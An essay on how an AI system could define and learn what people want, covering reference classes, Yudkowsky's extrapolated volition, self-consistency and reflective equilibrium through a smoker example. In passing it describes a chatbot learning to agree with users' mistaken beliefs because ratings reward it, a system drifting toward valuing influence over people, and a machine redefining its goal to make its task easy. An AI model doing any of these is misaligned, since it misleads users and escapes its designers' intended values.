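A system can use more than one ranking to represent people's priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that sorts people into groups with similar priorities. It learns what each value means from comparisons such as "which of these two journeys was safer?", and how much weight each group gives to each value from comparisons of the journeys overall. It then works out a way of behaving that suits each group. In the 60/40 example, such a system could represent both groups instead of only the larger one.

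The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated agents with known priorities. In one test, 15 firefighters with five different sets of priorities balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm found four or five groups, and the groups' priorities predicted about 97 per cent of the agents' preferences in comparisons held back from training, against 92 per cent for an existing method. In the other test, 28 agents with 14 sets of priorities weighed speed, safety and comfort on a car journey. The algorithm found between four and six groups and predicted 91 per cent of preferences, against 89 per cent for the existing method. It was less successful at learning what comfort meant, and disagreed with the agents roughly a quarter of the time.

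The method's results are promising, but simulated agents can't show how much real people differ or how misleading a real sample could be. Because the score is an average over agents, it could also hide errors about a small minority. If the algorithm got every preference of one agent out of 28 wrong, the score would fall by less than four percentage points. When the groups share one road or one hospital, somebody still has to decide whose preferences take priority.

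The method's most important assumption is that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues need this assumption to compare one agent's priorities with another's. In a companion paper about individual agents, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues acknowledge that fairness can mean balanced give and take to some people and an equal division of work to others.

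They suggest that medicine is a field where people agree about what values such as autonomy mean. That may be true of most appointments, but it is doubtful when, for example, a frightened 74-year-old woman wants to leave hospital tonight. Two doctors could care equally about her autonomy and still disagree about whether letting her go would respect it. An algorithm that learned a single meaning of autonomy from both would have to override at least one doctor's view before it began to look for groups.

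## Can any rule pick out the right reference class?

The two doctors disagree about what respecting a patient's autonomy means, but they might still agree on a rule for choosing which cases to learn from. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several such rules. Nora, the smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke, is a hard test for them because correcting her factual beliefs can't settle what she wants.

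### The narrowest class and the broadest

Reichenbach's own answer was to take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes his example of a man of twenty-one with tuberculosis. To estimate how long he will live, we should look at other men of twenty-one with tuberculosis, and not at everyone of his age. We can ignore his initials, because they make no difference to the death rate. In general, a feature C is irrelevant to an outcome A within a class K if

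$$P(A\mid K\text{ and }C)=P(A\mid K)$$

Suppose a shopping system has to predict whether Nora would be glad, a year from now, if it stopped buying her cigarettes. (The smoking figures here are invented.) Of 5,000 smokers whose systems had done this, 45 per cent were glad a year later. Of the 800 among them who had said beforehand that they wanted to stop, 70 per cent were glad. Only six of the 800 had also started smoking at thirty, as Nora did, which is too few to rely on, so Reichenbach's rule gives 70 per cent.

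Now suppose the system has to predict whether Nora will smoke tomorrow. The probability is 98 per cent both for smokers in general and for those who want to stop, so her wish to stop is now irrelevant and the system may ignore it. Someone has to choose an outcome to predict before Reichenbach's rule can show which facts about Nora matter. But people who disagree about what her volition is mostly disagree about which outcome to choose, her smoking tomorrow or her being glad next year.

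The rule also has a problem within statistics, because sometimes two classes give different figures and nobody has data on the people who belong to both. Many philosophers agree with Reichenbach that we can then conclude nothing, though Thorn disputes this in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Roth and Tolbert repeat a well-known puzzle of this kind, in which only 10 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 per cent based on all the spectators, 10 per cent based on the scouts and 33 per cent based on the Canadians.

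The counts in the puzzle decide between these figures, although the puzzle is supposed to show that the evidence can't. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups. Only Alfred does, so he must have paid. Conflicting classes can therefore sometimes yield an answer, but surveys of smokers are unlikely to provide counts that allow this kind of deduction.

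A different rule, Salmon's, is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, he calls a class homogeneous for an outcome if no set of properties divides it into parts where the outcome is more or less frequent. There must be no such division, even one that nobody has found. If 70 per cent of smokers who want to stop are glad afterwards, whatever their age or star sign, the system should not waste data by subdividing them.

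Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can check that a class meets this condition, because finite data can't rule out every possible division. Fetzer argues that almost no class could even meet it. His example is the last time he tried to start his car, a red 1970 Audi, on a misty morning in Lexington, half an hour after a cup of coffee. With enough details, the description fits only one event. The frequency in a class of one is either 0 or 1, so any class with a frequency in between can be divided further. Both rules therefore end up with a class that contains only the case in question.

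Fetzer also separates features that change a frequency from features that cause an outcome. If every man of twenty-one had tuberculosis, the disease would make no difference to any frequency among them, but it would still kill some of them. Similarly, if every smoker in the survey is dependent on nicotine, a statistician can safely leave dependence out of a forecast. But leaving it out could be a serious omission for a system that is learning what wanting is, because disagreements about Nora are largely about whether a craving that comes from dependence should count.

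Roth and Tolbert recommend that forecasters who deal with large numbers of people make a model's average prediction match the observed rate in every class anyone has thought to check, rather than look for the single right class. They estimate that correcting two reasonably good models wherever they disagree could bring them within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 per cent of people after at most 800 rounds, using about 34,000 records. But each correction relies on recorded outcomes, and there is no record of what Nora's volition turned out to be.

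Hájek argued that it doesn't help to stop thinking of probabilities as frequencies, either. If a probability is a share of equally possible cases, for instance, it depends on how we list the cases. If it is a degree of belief, and any consistent set of beliefs is allowed, the reference class problem disappears, but we are left with no guidance about what to believe. If people are then advised to match their beliefs to frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use.

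Hájek's solution to part of the problem is to treat every probability as conditional. Nora has one probability of being glad given that she smokes, and another given that she smokes and wants to stop, and both are correct. He concedes that this leaves open which one should guide a decision. Similarly, we could say that Nora wants the cigarette in the sense of present choice and doesn't want it in Frankfurt's sense. That is true, but the system still has to decide whether to buy the packet.

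### The shortest description

In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that runs a city's traffic. Its programmers tell it that vehicle 4,383 should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour, then that vehicle 4,384 should, and so on for thousands of vehicles, but they never say that vehicles in general should. An accident stops them before they have mentioned vehicle 4,145, and the system has to decide for itself how fast that vehicle should go.

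Most people would guess 40 because they prefer compact descriptions, a tendency Yudkowsky calls minimum encoding. Someone who looks at a grid of 10,000 letters, all C except for one D, sees a grid of Cs rather than 10,000 separate facts, and wonders how the D got there. "Every vehicle at 40" is likewise much shorter than a list of thousands of speeds, and it also covers vehicle 4,145.

The system could have such an expectation too, and even a weak one might be enough to act on. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent chance each to its goal staying the same over time and to the programmers having been willing to say 40. Together, these give a 1 per cent probability that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 40, and if the system has no reason to do otherwise, it will send the vehicle off.

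This is a good argument that the system would guess, but a weaker one that it would guess correctly. Suppose vehicle 4,145 is the first ambulance. "Every vehicle at 40" is still the shortest description of everything the programmers have said, although they would probably have let an ambulance go faster. A shopping system has the same problem with Nora if its first 4,000 customers were pleased to get exactly what was on their lists. "People want what they put on their lists" is short and fits every case so far. An account that mentions cravings and regret is longer and fits those cases no better, so the system buys the cigarettes.

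An unintended rule can also be about as simple as the intended one. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a forum post, discusses a simplified chatbot that learns from human ratings. Its trainers hope it will learn honesty, which means comparing each answer with its own beliefs. But predicting the ratings also requires it to keep track of the user's beliefs, and comparing each answer with those is about as simple. When the user is wrong, an answer that agrees with them tends to get a better rating than a true one, so the unintended rule fits the ratings better and the chatbot may learn it instead.

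The post says that current chatbots work differently, because they start from human writing. But a system that Nora rated every evening could go wrong in much the same way. It might learn to buy whatever earned a good rating, and so find out whether she is crosser on days with or without a cigarette, which isn't what it was meant to learn.

### Patterns that different learners find

Perhaps most learners would find the intended definition anyway, because it matches a real pattern in the world. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds of many designs, including human minds and likely AI systems, will come to use roughly the same concepts. An alien who studied the Earth would probably group trees together, as we do.

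A category can reflect a real pattern even if its boundaries are unclear. People may disagree about whether a log is a tree, but the category "tree" is useful because much of what a botanist learns from logs also holds for standing trees. If volition is a category like this, the AI system's designers only need to give it enough examples to find the pattern, without deciding every borderline case.

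The best evidence that learners converge comes from comparing neural networks. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can check whether two networks treat the same items as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

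Much of the apparent convergence came from the networks' size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that even unrelated networks get a similarity score above zero, and on many measures the score rises with the length of the lists. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, so deeper networks can look more alike even when they aren't. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that a dog in one network might be matched with a bridge in the other, and counting only the similarity beyond what shuffling produced.

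After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched well beyond chance in which items were closest to which, but not in how far apart the items were. The match in neighbours is hard to explain by size, because with 1,001 items and ten neighbours for each, unrelated networks would share only about 1 per cent of their neighbours, however long their lists were.

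Researchers still disagree about what this means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbours and of overall structure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Another critique found that agreement about neighbours collapses in larger sets of items, and inferred that networks share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to the method, because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance when there are more items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

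All this is decent evidence that "tree" is more than a human quirk, but much weaker evidence about volition. Gröger and colleagues compared networks on general images and text, not on concepts of value. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that love may be harder to learn for a mind without the brain circuitry for it, and that kindness and helpfulness may be less natural categories than they seem to us. Present language models probably agree about how people use the word "want", since they learned it from human writing, but people use the word for cravings as well as considered wishes.

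The agreement about nearest neighbours that survived the correction wouldn't settle Nora's case either. Two networks might both place her craving and her wish to stop among the nearest neighbours of wanting. To choose between the craving and the wish, a system would have to compare their distances from wanting, and those distances differ between the networks.

We could instead use the test that worked for logs and ask whether facts about one case carry over to another. The café customer who ordered stale cake changes her order when she hears how old it is. Hearing about the risks again changes nothing for Nora, though something that helps people stop biting their nails might help her too. Mistaken orders and unwanted habits therefore look like two natural categories. A system could discover both without being able to determine which should define volition. The rule is useful mainly for excluding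 artificial definitions, such as one that groups happy people with molecular smileys.

### Looking for the causes of a judgement

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models can't by itself show what their internal states represent. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. A certain pattern of brain activity usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but in poor light a horse may set it off too. We can't tell by counting the occasions whether the pattern means "dog" and the horse set it off by mistake, or whether it means "dog, or horse in poor light" and there was no mistake. We also need a way to distinguish the causes that fix the pattern's meaning from those that produce errors.

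In Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal, the system looks for the causes of people's moral judgements. He calls these causes shapers, which are beliefs and dispositions that produce moral judgements or change other shapers. Suppose a woman proposes that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as anyone else's. Most of us would object that people are morally equal. That belief rests on a more general tendency to demand a reason before treating people differently. Both the belief and the tendency are shapers. If she replies that people with those surnames give 90 per cent of all mime performances, the system can check whether that is true.

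An anchor is a judgement, or another part of the system's goals, whose causes the system doesn't fully know. A programmer may feel sure that something is a bad idea without being able to say why. The system then assumes there may be a good reason and looks for it by asking her questions or using what it knows about people. If she gives an argument and it turns out to be wrong, the system doesn't immediately discard her conclusion, because she may have had a better reason that she couldn't put into words.

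The system can then correct some of the programmers' mistakes. Suppose a programmer says that A is right, and the system infers that she based this on a shaper B and a false belief C. It keeps B, replaces C with the true belief D, and works out what follows, which may be a different judgement, E. For example, a trainer might label Nora's case "no cigarettes" because he thinks people should be able to live as they wish and believes that smokers who say they want to stop are always glad afterwards. In the invented survey, 30 per cent of them weren't. The system could keep his concern for how people wish to live, correct his belief about smokers, and conclude that it should at least ask Nora first.

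This is better than copying his label, because the system learns something even from a partly mistaken judgement. Yudkowsky also expects the result to depend less on who the trainers are. When people have to keep answering "why?", they tend to end up giving reasons they think anyone would accept, so two systems that learn those reasons should differ less than their trainers do. This is plausible for P-people. In Nora's case, though, one trainer may end with "people should decide for themselves" and another with "people should be able to live as they wish to", and most people accept both.

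It is much harder to say which causes are errors when no belief is false. Nora's craving comes from years of nicotine. Her wish to stop might come partly from her father's contempt for smokers and partly from a poster of a diseased lung. Besides factual errors, Yudkowsky would discount rationalisations and try to compensate for ideas spreading because they appeal to hatred and fear. The poster appeals to fear, but it is accurate. If the system discounts the poster's influence, Nora's wish to stop loses some of its support, but otherwise the system needs a reason for treating this fear differently from others.

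One answer to Fodor's problem, which Landau and Keren describe, is to ask what a state is for. On this view, the pattern of brain activity means "dog" because it evolved to help the animal respond to dogs. By the same reasoning, Nora's craving looks like an error, since nicotine acts on brain systems that evolved for pursuing other things. But the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. Nora has spent years learning to get cigarettes, so by his standard her craving may be serving its function.

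The origin of a desire may not matter. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a person. A copy of Nora created this way at ten o'clock would want a cigarette at eleven and wish she didn't. Her craving and her wish to stop would both come from the lightning, so a system that looked only at origins would have no reason to favour one over the other. Yet she would seem to have the same problem as Nora and need the same help.

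Yudkowsky states the general principle that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. He compares an invalid cause to a slip in typing. If someone plans to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly", the q wasn't part of the plan, so they delete it. This works as long as there is a plan to compare the result with. But if we trace causes back far enough, we reach a time before life, when nothing was valid, so something invalid must at some point have had a valid effect. He admits this flaw, and replies that if we used the principle to eliminate everything, we would eliminate the principle too.

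### Acting on several definitions at once

A system could also refuse to choose. It would give each definition a probability and pick the action with the highest average score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_i p_i\,U_i(a)$$

Here p_i is the probability of definition i, and U_i(a) is how good action a is by that definition. The method works well when all the definitions favour the same action. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a system is unsure which of two goals is right and can ask its programmers. Asking raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 90 per cent, whichever goal is right, so it should ask, and it doesn't first have to decide which goal is more likely.

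The two definitions favour different actions in Nora's case. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.4 to the definition based on her present choice and 0.6 to the one based on the desires she wants to have. By the first definition, buying the packet scores 1 and not buying it scores 0. By the second, the scores are reversed. Buying then averages 0.4 and not buying 0.6, so the system doesn't buy. But this assumes that a point is worth the same on both scales. If a point by the first definition is worth two by the second, the averages become 0.8 and 0.6, and the system buys. We can't work out the relative worth of the points from the definitions, because each one only scores actions on its own scale.

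One remedy is to rescale each definition's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result then depends on which options the system considers. Suppose it also considers a place at a clinic that would end Nora's craving for good. By the second definition, the clinic improves on buying the packet by four times as much as not buying it does, so the score for not buying falls to 0.25. By the first definition, the clinic scores 0 because Nora hasn't chosen it.

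| Option | Present choice (probability 0.4) | Desires she wants to have (probability 0.6) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cigarettes | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Don't buy them | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Book the clinic | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The system tries to book the clinic, which seems sensible. But if the clinic is full and the system keeps these scores, it will buy the cigarettes. It wouldn't have bought them if the clinic had never been among its options. Choosing by a vote, with each definition's top-ranked option weighted by that definition's probability, would avoid the problem of scales, but a mild preference under one definition would then count as much as a disaster under another.

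We also need a basis for the probabilities, and cases on which the definitions agree can't provide one. Giving every definition the same weight still leaves a choice, because the result depends on how we count them. If we treat Brandt's and Railton's versions of full information separately, there are seven definitions to apply to Nora. Four of them favour the cigarette, assuming she still enjoys it and her craving would survive vivid exposure to the facts. But present choice and choice corrected for false belief always agree about someone with no false beliefs. If we count those two as one, only three of the six definitions favour the cigarette.

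Mixing definitions is probably still safer than relying on one, since the system would at least take account of a serious objection to what it was about to do. Its designers would have to choose which definitions to include, how to weight them and how to compare their scales.

### Letting volition choose

The designers might prefer to leave those choices to the people the system is meant to serve. Under that rule, the right definition of volition would be the one that people's own volition would select. Yudkowsky came close to proposing this in 2001. After repeatedly warning against goals that depend on themselves, he suggested that the shapers could decide which causes are valid, then asked whether he had just contradicted himself.

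In Nora's case, the system would try to find out what she would want it to count as her volition. This is appealing because neither a programmer nor a statistician would have to decide for her. But to find out what she would want, the system already needs a definition of volition, and it could start from any of the definitions that give different answers about her cigarette.

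## Can a definition of volition agree with itself and still be wrong?

Yudkowsky adopted a version of this rule in 2004, in which a person's volition includes only the desires that the person would want it to include. The system checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it works out what kind of AI Fred's volition would favour.

Suppose the system decides whether Nora's craving for a cigarette should count by looking at the desires she wants to have. It then ignores the craving and counts her wish to be rid of it. Now suppose it goes by what she chooses instead. It shows her a form with two boxes, "buy what I choose" and "buy what I would rather want", and she ticks the first because that is how she gets her cigarette. Both definitions are self-consistent, meaning that each one selects itself when the system uses it to decide how to define volition. But they lead to different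 decisions about whether to buy the packet.

Self-consistency does exclude some definitions. If Nora saw the form at bedtime, when she wasn't craving a cigarette, she might tick the second box. Her present choice would then be to stop going by her present choices. But the system would have reached a different definition only because it asked at a different time of day.

A ridiculous definition can pass the same test. Yudkowsky imagines a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his volition from the waving of its leaves. He thinks Fred would object, but under this definition only the leaves count. If a breeze moves them in the direction that means "yes", the definition is correct by its own standard. We know it is wrong because we take Fred's objection into account, and the program doesn't.

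### A toy rule

A small calculation can show how much might depend on the starting definition. The rule is invented for illustration and isn't a model of anyone's mind. Suppose the system gives a weight w to Nora's reflective desires, such as her wish to stop smoking, and the remaining 1 − w to her present choices. To revise w, it imagines drawing three of her wants at random, each with a probability w of being reflective. Reflective desires favour counting reflective desires, present choices favour counting present choices, and the majority wins. The new weight is the probability that at least two of the three are reflective:

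$$w_{\text{new}}=3w^2(1-w)+w^3=3w^2-2w^3$$

| Revisions so far | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

One system ends up ignoring Nora's reflective desires and the other ends up counting almost nothing else. Both endpoints are stable. If someone raised the weight from 0 to 0.1, the next revision would lower it to 0.028. A weight of exactly 0.5 would not change, but 0.51 would become 0.515 and keep rising. Neither system would find anything to correct at the end, even though the difference between them came entirely from somebody's initial guess.

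Another rule could lead every system to the same value, wherever it started. Suppose each revision halves the distance between w and 0.8. A system that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.6 and then 0.7, one that starts at 1 moves to 0.9 and then 0.85, and both approach 0.8. Their agreement doesn't show that 0.8 is right, because whoever wrote the rule chose that number.

Nobody knows which of these rules human reflection resembles more, if either. A LessWrong comment from 2013, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, suggests that one person could have several stable sets of moral views, depending on the order in which they consider the arguments. They could also have none, and keep changing their mind as they revisit the same arguments.

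### Would any acceptable endpoint do?

Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition may settle into different self-consistent ones, or may all reach much the same one. He suggests that a system could survey the possible starting and final definitions and use the opinions humane philosophers might have of them to see whether one stands out as best. If several final definitions remain, each best by its own criterion, he would accept any of them as long as people end up in a nice place to live. He admits that the programmers' choices might greatly affect the future, but says that a bird chirping outside their window might too.

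That attitude is sensible if the endpoints differ only over whether the system should remind Nora once or twice that she wants to stop smoking, but less comfortable if one system sells her cigarettes for the rest of her life and the other never does. "A nice place to live" also has to be judged by some standard. If each definition supplies its own, they all pass, including the potted plant. Judging them by a separate standard would avoid this, but then an endpoint would be acceptable because it met that standard, and the definition's agreement with itself would add little. Consulting imaginary philosophers doesn't solve the problem, since the system needs a definition of volition to work out what they would think.

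Two years earlier, in his June 2002 reply to Anand, Yudkowsky had been stricter. He wanted a strategy that would lead to the same AI whoever the programmers were. He thought that if small differences at the start could change how good the outcome was, any imperfection in the programmers would put humanity's whole future at risk. But he allowed that there might be a range of equally good outcomes with no central point, in which case the programmers should aim for a "typical" one, regardless of where their own views lay in that range.

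Aiming for a typical outcome is fair to people who didn't write the program, since the programmers can't pick the endpoint nearest to themselves. But to say which endpoint is typical, we need a reference class of starting points. In the toy rule, the system can't settle on the average of 0 and 1, because a weight of 0.5 is unstable. We could choose the endpoint that most starting points lead to, but if starting weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of them lead to each. If we took the weights from a survey of economists instead, most might be below 0.5, and the typical endpoint would then be 0.

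A rule can also last because it is hard to remove. Yudkowsky had drafted rules under which the system would strike something like a political compromise when people's volitions conflicted. He then noticed that a compromise rule is nearly impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it. Such a rule might survive every review even if most people would have preferred another one from the start. He therefore decided that a sufficiently strong majority should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely.

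### How revision can end badly

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong argues that testing a value system by its own standards can't ensure an acceptable result. Someone trying to make their morality consistent stops when they no longer feel any urge to change it, whether or not they have kept the views they started with. They may hope that those views will lead them somewhere good, but when they stop, they know only that they are satisfied. He points out that a nasty extrapolated volition would also be coherent and have no desire to extrapolate further.

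Armstrong also thinks that mistakes tend to make the process stop too soon. Someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom will find the two difficult to balance. Dropping one makes the problem much easier, and afterward they have no reason to bring it back. Similarly, if a system stopped counting Nora's wish to quit smoking, her volition would look much less muddled.

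The timing of an error can matter as much as its size. In the toy rule, suppose the weight starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.648 after one revision, and then an error subtracts 0.15. The weight is now 0.498, just below the midpoint, and further revisions will slowly reduce it to 0. After six revisions, the same error would reduce the weight from 0.998 to 0.848, and the next revision would raise it to about 0.94. The system recovers from the late error, but after the early one it settles on 0 and treats that as its considered view.

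A system might lose values by simplifying them, even if it makes no mistake. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides some of the rest. The process involves a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping one's existing values.

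One of Ngo's examples closely resembles extrapolated volition. An AI system that values obedience and human morality might combine them into "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting". In another example, a system that values appearing trustworthy and having emotional connections with people comes to value influence over them. Ngo doesn't think systematization is always bad, but he thinks it is hard to predict or detect.

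He also explains how a value could disappear completely. If a system combines all but one of its values into a single principle, the remaining one will look disproportionately complicated, and further training may remove it. Suppose the café's system has learned to bring people what they order, warn them about stale cake, respect their diets and leave them alone if they want to be left alone. It might combine the first three into "maximise how satisfied customers are with their food" and drop the fourth because it doesn't fit. Its values would then be simpler and more consistent, and a waiter who had never seen the earlier version couldn't tell from this that one was missing.

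This is a conjecture about how AI systems could develop, and Ngo gives reasons to doubt its extreme versions. People rarely feel a need to systematize their tastes in food, for instance. Human brains also have tighter limits on size and data, so AI systems may need simplicity less than people do and may therefore be more reluctant to give up their original values.

A system could also change its definition to make its job easier. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses the term "thinkful wishing" for changing what we want to match how things are, as when we decide that we never wanted the grapes we couldn't reach. Petersen worries that a machine able to revise its own values would have an incentive to do this. Helping Nora to stop smoking is difficult, and the system might fail. If it instead defines her volition as whatever she picks, it can serve that volition perfectly by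 buying what is on her list.

### Ways to avoid a bad ending

Armstrong lists four kinds of solution: make fewer errors, specify the right values in advance, stay close to the starting point, or work out what bad endpoints have in common and avoid them. Making fewer errors is worthwhile, but under the toy rule the systems that started at 0.4 and 0.6 made no errors and still ended up at opposite extremes. Designers who could specify the right values in advance wouldn't need the process. Staying close to the starting point limits the damage from bad revisions, but it also limits improvement. For the gay man who is ashamed of his attraction to men, a system that stayed close to his present views would keep the shame.

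One commenter suggested a test for bad endpoints, which is that a morality should not get simpler as it becomes more consistent. It should develop like a body of law, not shrink to something like the Ten Commandments. Armstrong replied that he had proposed something similar, a requirement that the system's values be about as complex as human ones. This would probably have preserved the café's fourth value. But another commenter gave the example of someone who applies one set of moral rules to people of one race and a different set to people of another. Replacing both with a single set makes that person's morality simpler, and surely better. A loss of complexity is therefore a useful warning, but people would still have to check what was lost.

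Sotala, in a comment on the same post, doubted that values need an endpoint. Societies have always changed their values as their circumstances changed, so he thought it might be better to ask how we want values to change than where they should end up. Someone else added that events shouldn't change faster than people's opinions of them, so that each generation more or less gets what it wants. This avoids locking in the first definition that happens to be stable. But the system would still have to decide this morning whether to buy the cigarettes, and for that it would need some interim definition of "what people want".

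Another suggestion was to replace moral philosophy with an accurate model of human moral psychology, including how people would judge unfamiliar cases. Critics answered that anyone building such a model must check it against people's intuitive judgements, and that researchers have no agreed standard for deciding which judgements to trust. A perfect psychological model of Nora would predict both the tick she makes at eleven and the one she makes at bedtime.

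### Coherence and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long objected to treating coherence as a test of truth, because incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent and because a coherent system may have no contact with the world. Two detective novels may each be free of contradictions but name different people as the murderer of the same duke, and the duke may never have existed. Nora's two definitions are also each coherent but incompatible, and the potted plant shows what can happen when a definition loses contact with the person it is about.

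Moral philosophers have discussed the same difficulty with reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how someone using the method starts with considered judgements about right and wrong, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they agree. In the "wide" version, which most supporters prefer, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology and other fields, with everything open to revision.

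Richard Brandt objected that a person's initial confidence in a judgement is no reason to think it credible, so reflective equilibrium may produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in 2010 with the example of someone who calmly and confidently judges that killing people at random is a duty. The usual version of the method would have to accept this as a considered judgement, and it might survive to the end. They propose admitting only judgements that are justified in the first place.

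Knight, who defends the method, doubts this demand, though it can look like common sense. Most other supporters reject it because deciding beforehand which judgements are justified settles much of what the reflection was supposed to settle. The same is true of volition. If designers exclude every desire that comes from shame, their system will reach a better answer about the ashamed man, but they can exclude those desires only because they have already concluded that shame is a poor guide to what he wants.

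Filtering can also remove the judgements that would have done the most good. Rawls proposed leaving out judgements that people hold with little confidence. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person on the far right who feels a slight pull towards equality and liberty but has no clear idea of either. If we exclude those faint judgements, this person loses the best chance of finding principles that support equality and liberty. The ashamed man may likewise suspect now and then that there is nothing wrong with him. A system that counted only his confident views would ignore this suspicion and have nothing to weigh against his shame.

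The main defence of reflective equilibrium is that its critics focus too much on the starting judgements and too little on the process. Someone who has worked through many principles and objections usually has a more credible view than someone who has considered only a few cases. If a person still concludes that random killing is a duty, the fault may lie with the person rather than the method, much as a creationist can follow scientific procedure and reach an unreasonable conclusion. T. M. Scanlon adds that we need not accept a result just because somebody reached it conscientiously. If two people reach different views, we can find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. For the systems that started at 0.4 and 0.6, that point is their starting weights, and we would need some basis other than self-consistency for preferring one.

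Other supporters agree that coherence isn't enough. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of the final commitments have some credibility independent of how well they fit together. They also want the result to be stable between the conservative pressure of the initial commitments and the progressive pressure of goals such as a systematic theory.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn this into a formula. An agent has a set of commitments C, a theory T and a record of the initial commitments C₀. The agent revises the theory to suit the commitments, then the commitments to suit the theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each revision maximises the overall score

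$$Z(C,T\mid C_0)=\alpha_A A(C,T)+\alpha_S S(T)+\alpha_F F(C\mid C_0)$$

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how systematic the theory is, and F how faithful the commitments are to the initial ones. The three weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and never lowers the score, but it may stop before it reaches the best available state. Even in this simplified model, the absence of any further urge to revise doesn't show that the agent has found the best answer.

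The faithfulness term answers part of Armstrong's objection, because the final score now depends on the starting commitments. How much it protects against the problem depends on its weight. Suppose one account of Nora's volition scores 0.8 for A, 0.5 for S and 0.9 for F, while a neater account scores 1, 1 and 0.4 (the scores are invented). With equal weights, the neater account wins by 0.80 to 0.73. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the neater account loses by 0.80 to 0.64. The formula doesn't determine the weights, and faithfulness wouldn't help if the starting commitments were bad.

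Petersen needs coherence for a different reason. If a machine corrects its supposed final goal by comparing it with some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. He proposes giving the machine a vague goal, such as happiness, and letting it work out the details by looking for the most coherent overall fit among its beliefs and aims. But he grants that no agent could seek coherence alone, because it needs other aims to make coherent. He therefore suggests starting with many simple aims that together point towards the complex one, roughly as hunger, tiredness and affection steer people towards a good life.

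Petersen illustrates the weighing with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines three, research, comfort and culture, with scores of 7, 8 and 4 for Harvard and 5, 6 and 9 for Columbia. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 favour Harvard by 67 to 61, while weights of 3, 3 and 4 favour Columbia by 69 to 61. After doing their real calculation, the Raiffas lived for a week as if they had decided, to see how well they slept, apparently because they wanted some evidence that didn't come from their own weights.

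*Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) examines the familiar criticism that reflective equilibrium either leads to relativism or relies on disguised moral intuition. Designers who let volition define itself face a similar choice. If they rely on self-consistency alone, they may have to accept whichever endpoint their starting definition leads to. If they reject some endpoints, they are relying on judgements they trust for reasons other than self-consistency. I think most people would agree that the second course is better, since it at least lets designers reject endpoints like the potted plant.

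### Three meanings of "wrong"

Whether a self-consistent definition can be wrong depends partly on what makes any definition right. Suppose first that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, including facts about which desires matter. A definition is then wrong if it gets those facts wrong, and all self-consistent definitions could be wrong at once. Yudkowsky believes his proposal allows for such facts. If some chain of moral reasoning would convince any human who listened with an open mind, extrapolating people's views should lead to it. He doubts that such a chain exists. But even if it does, the proposal covers only the moral facts that humans would come to accept.

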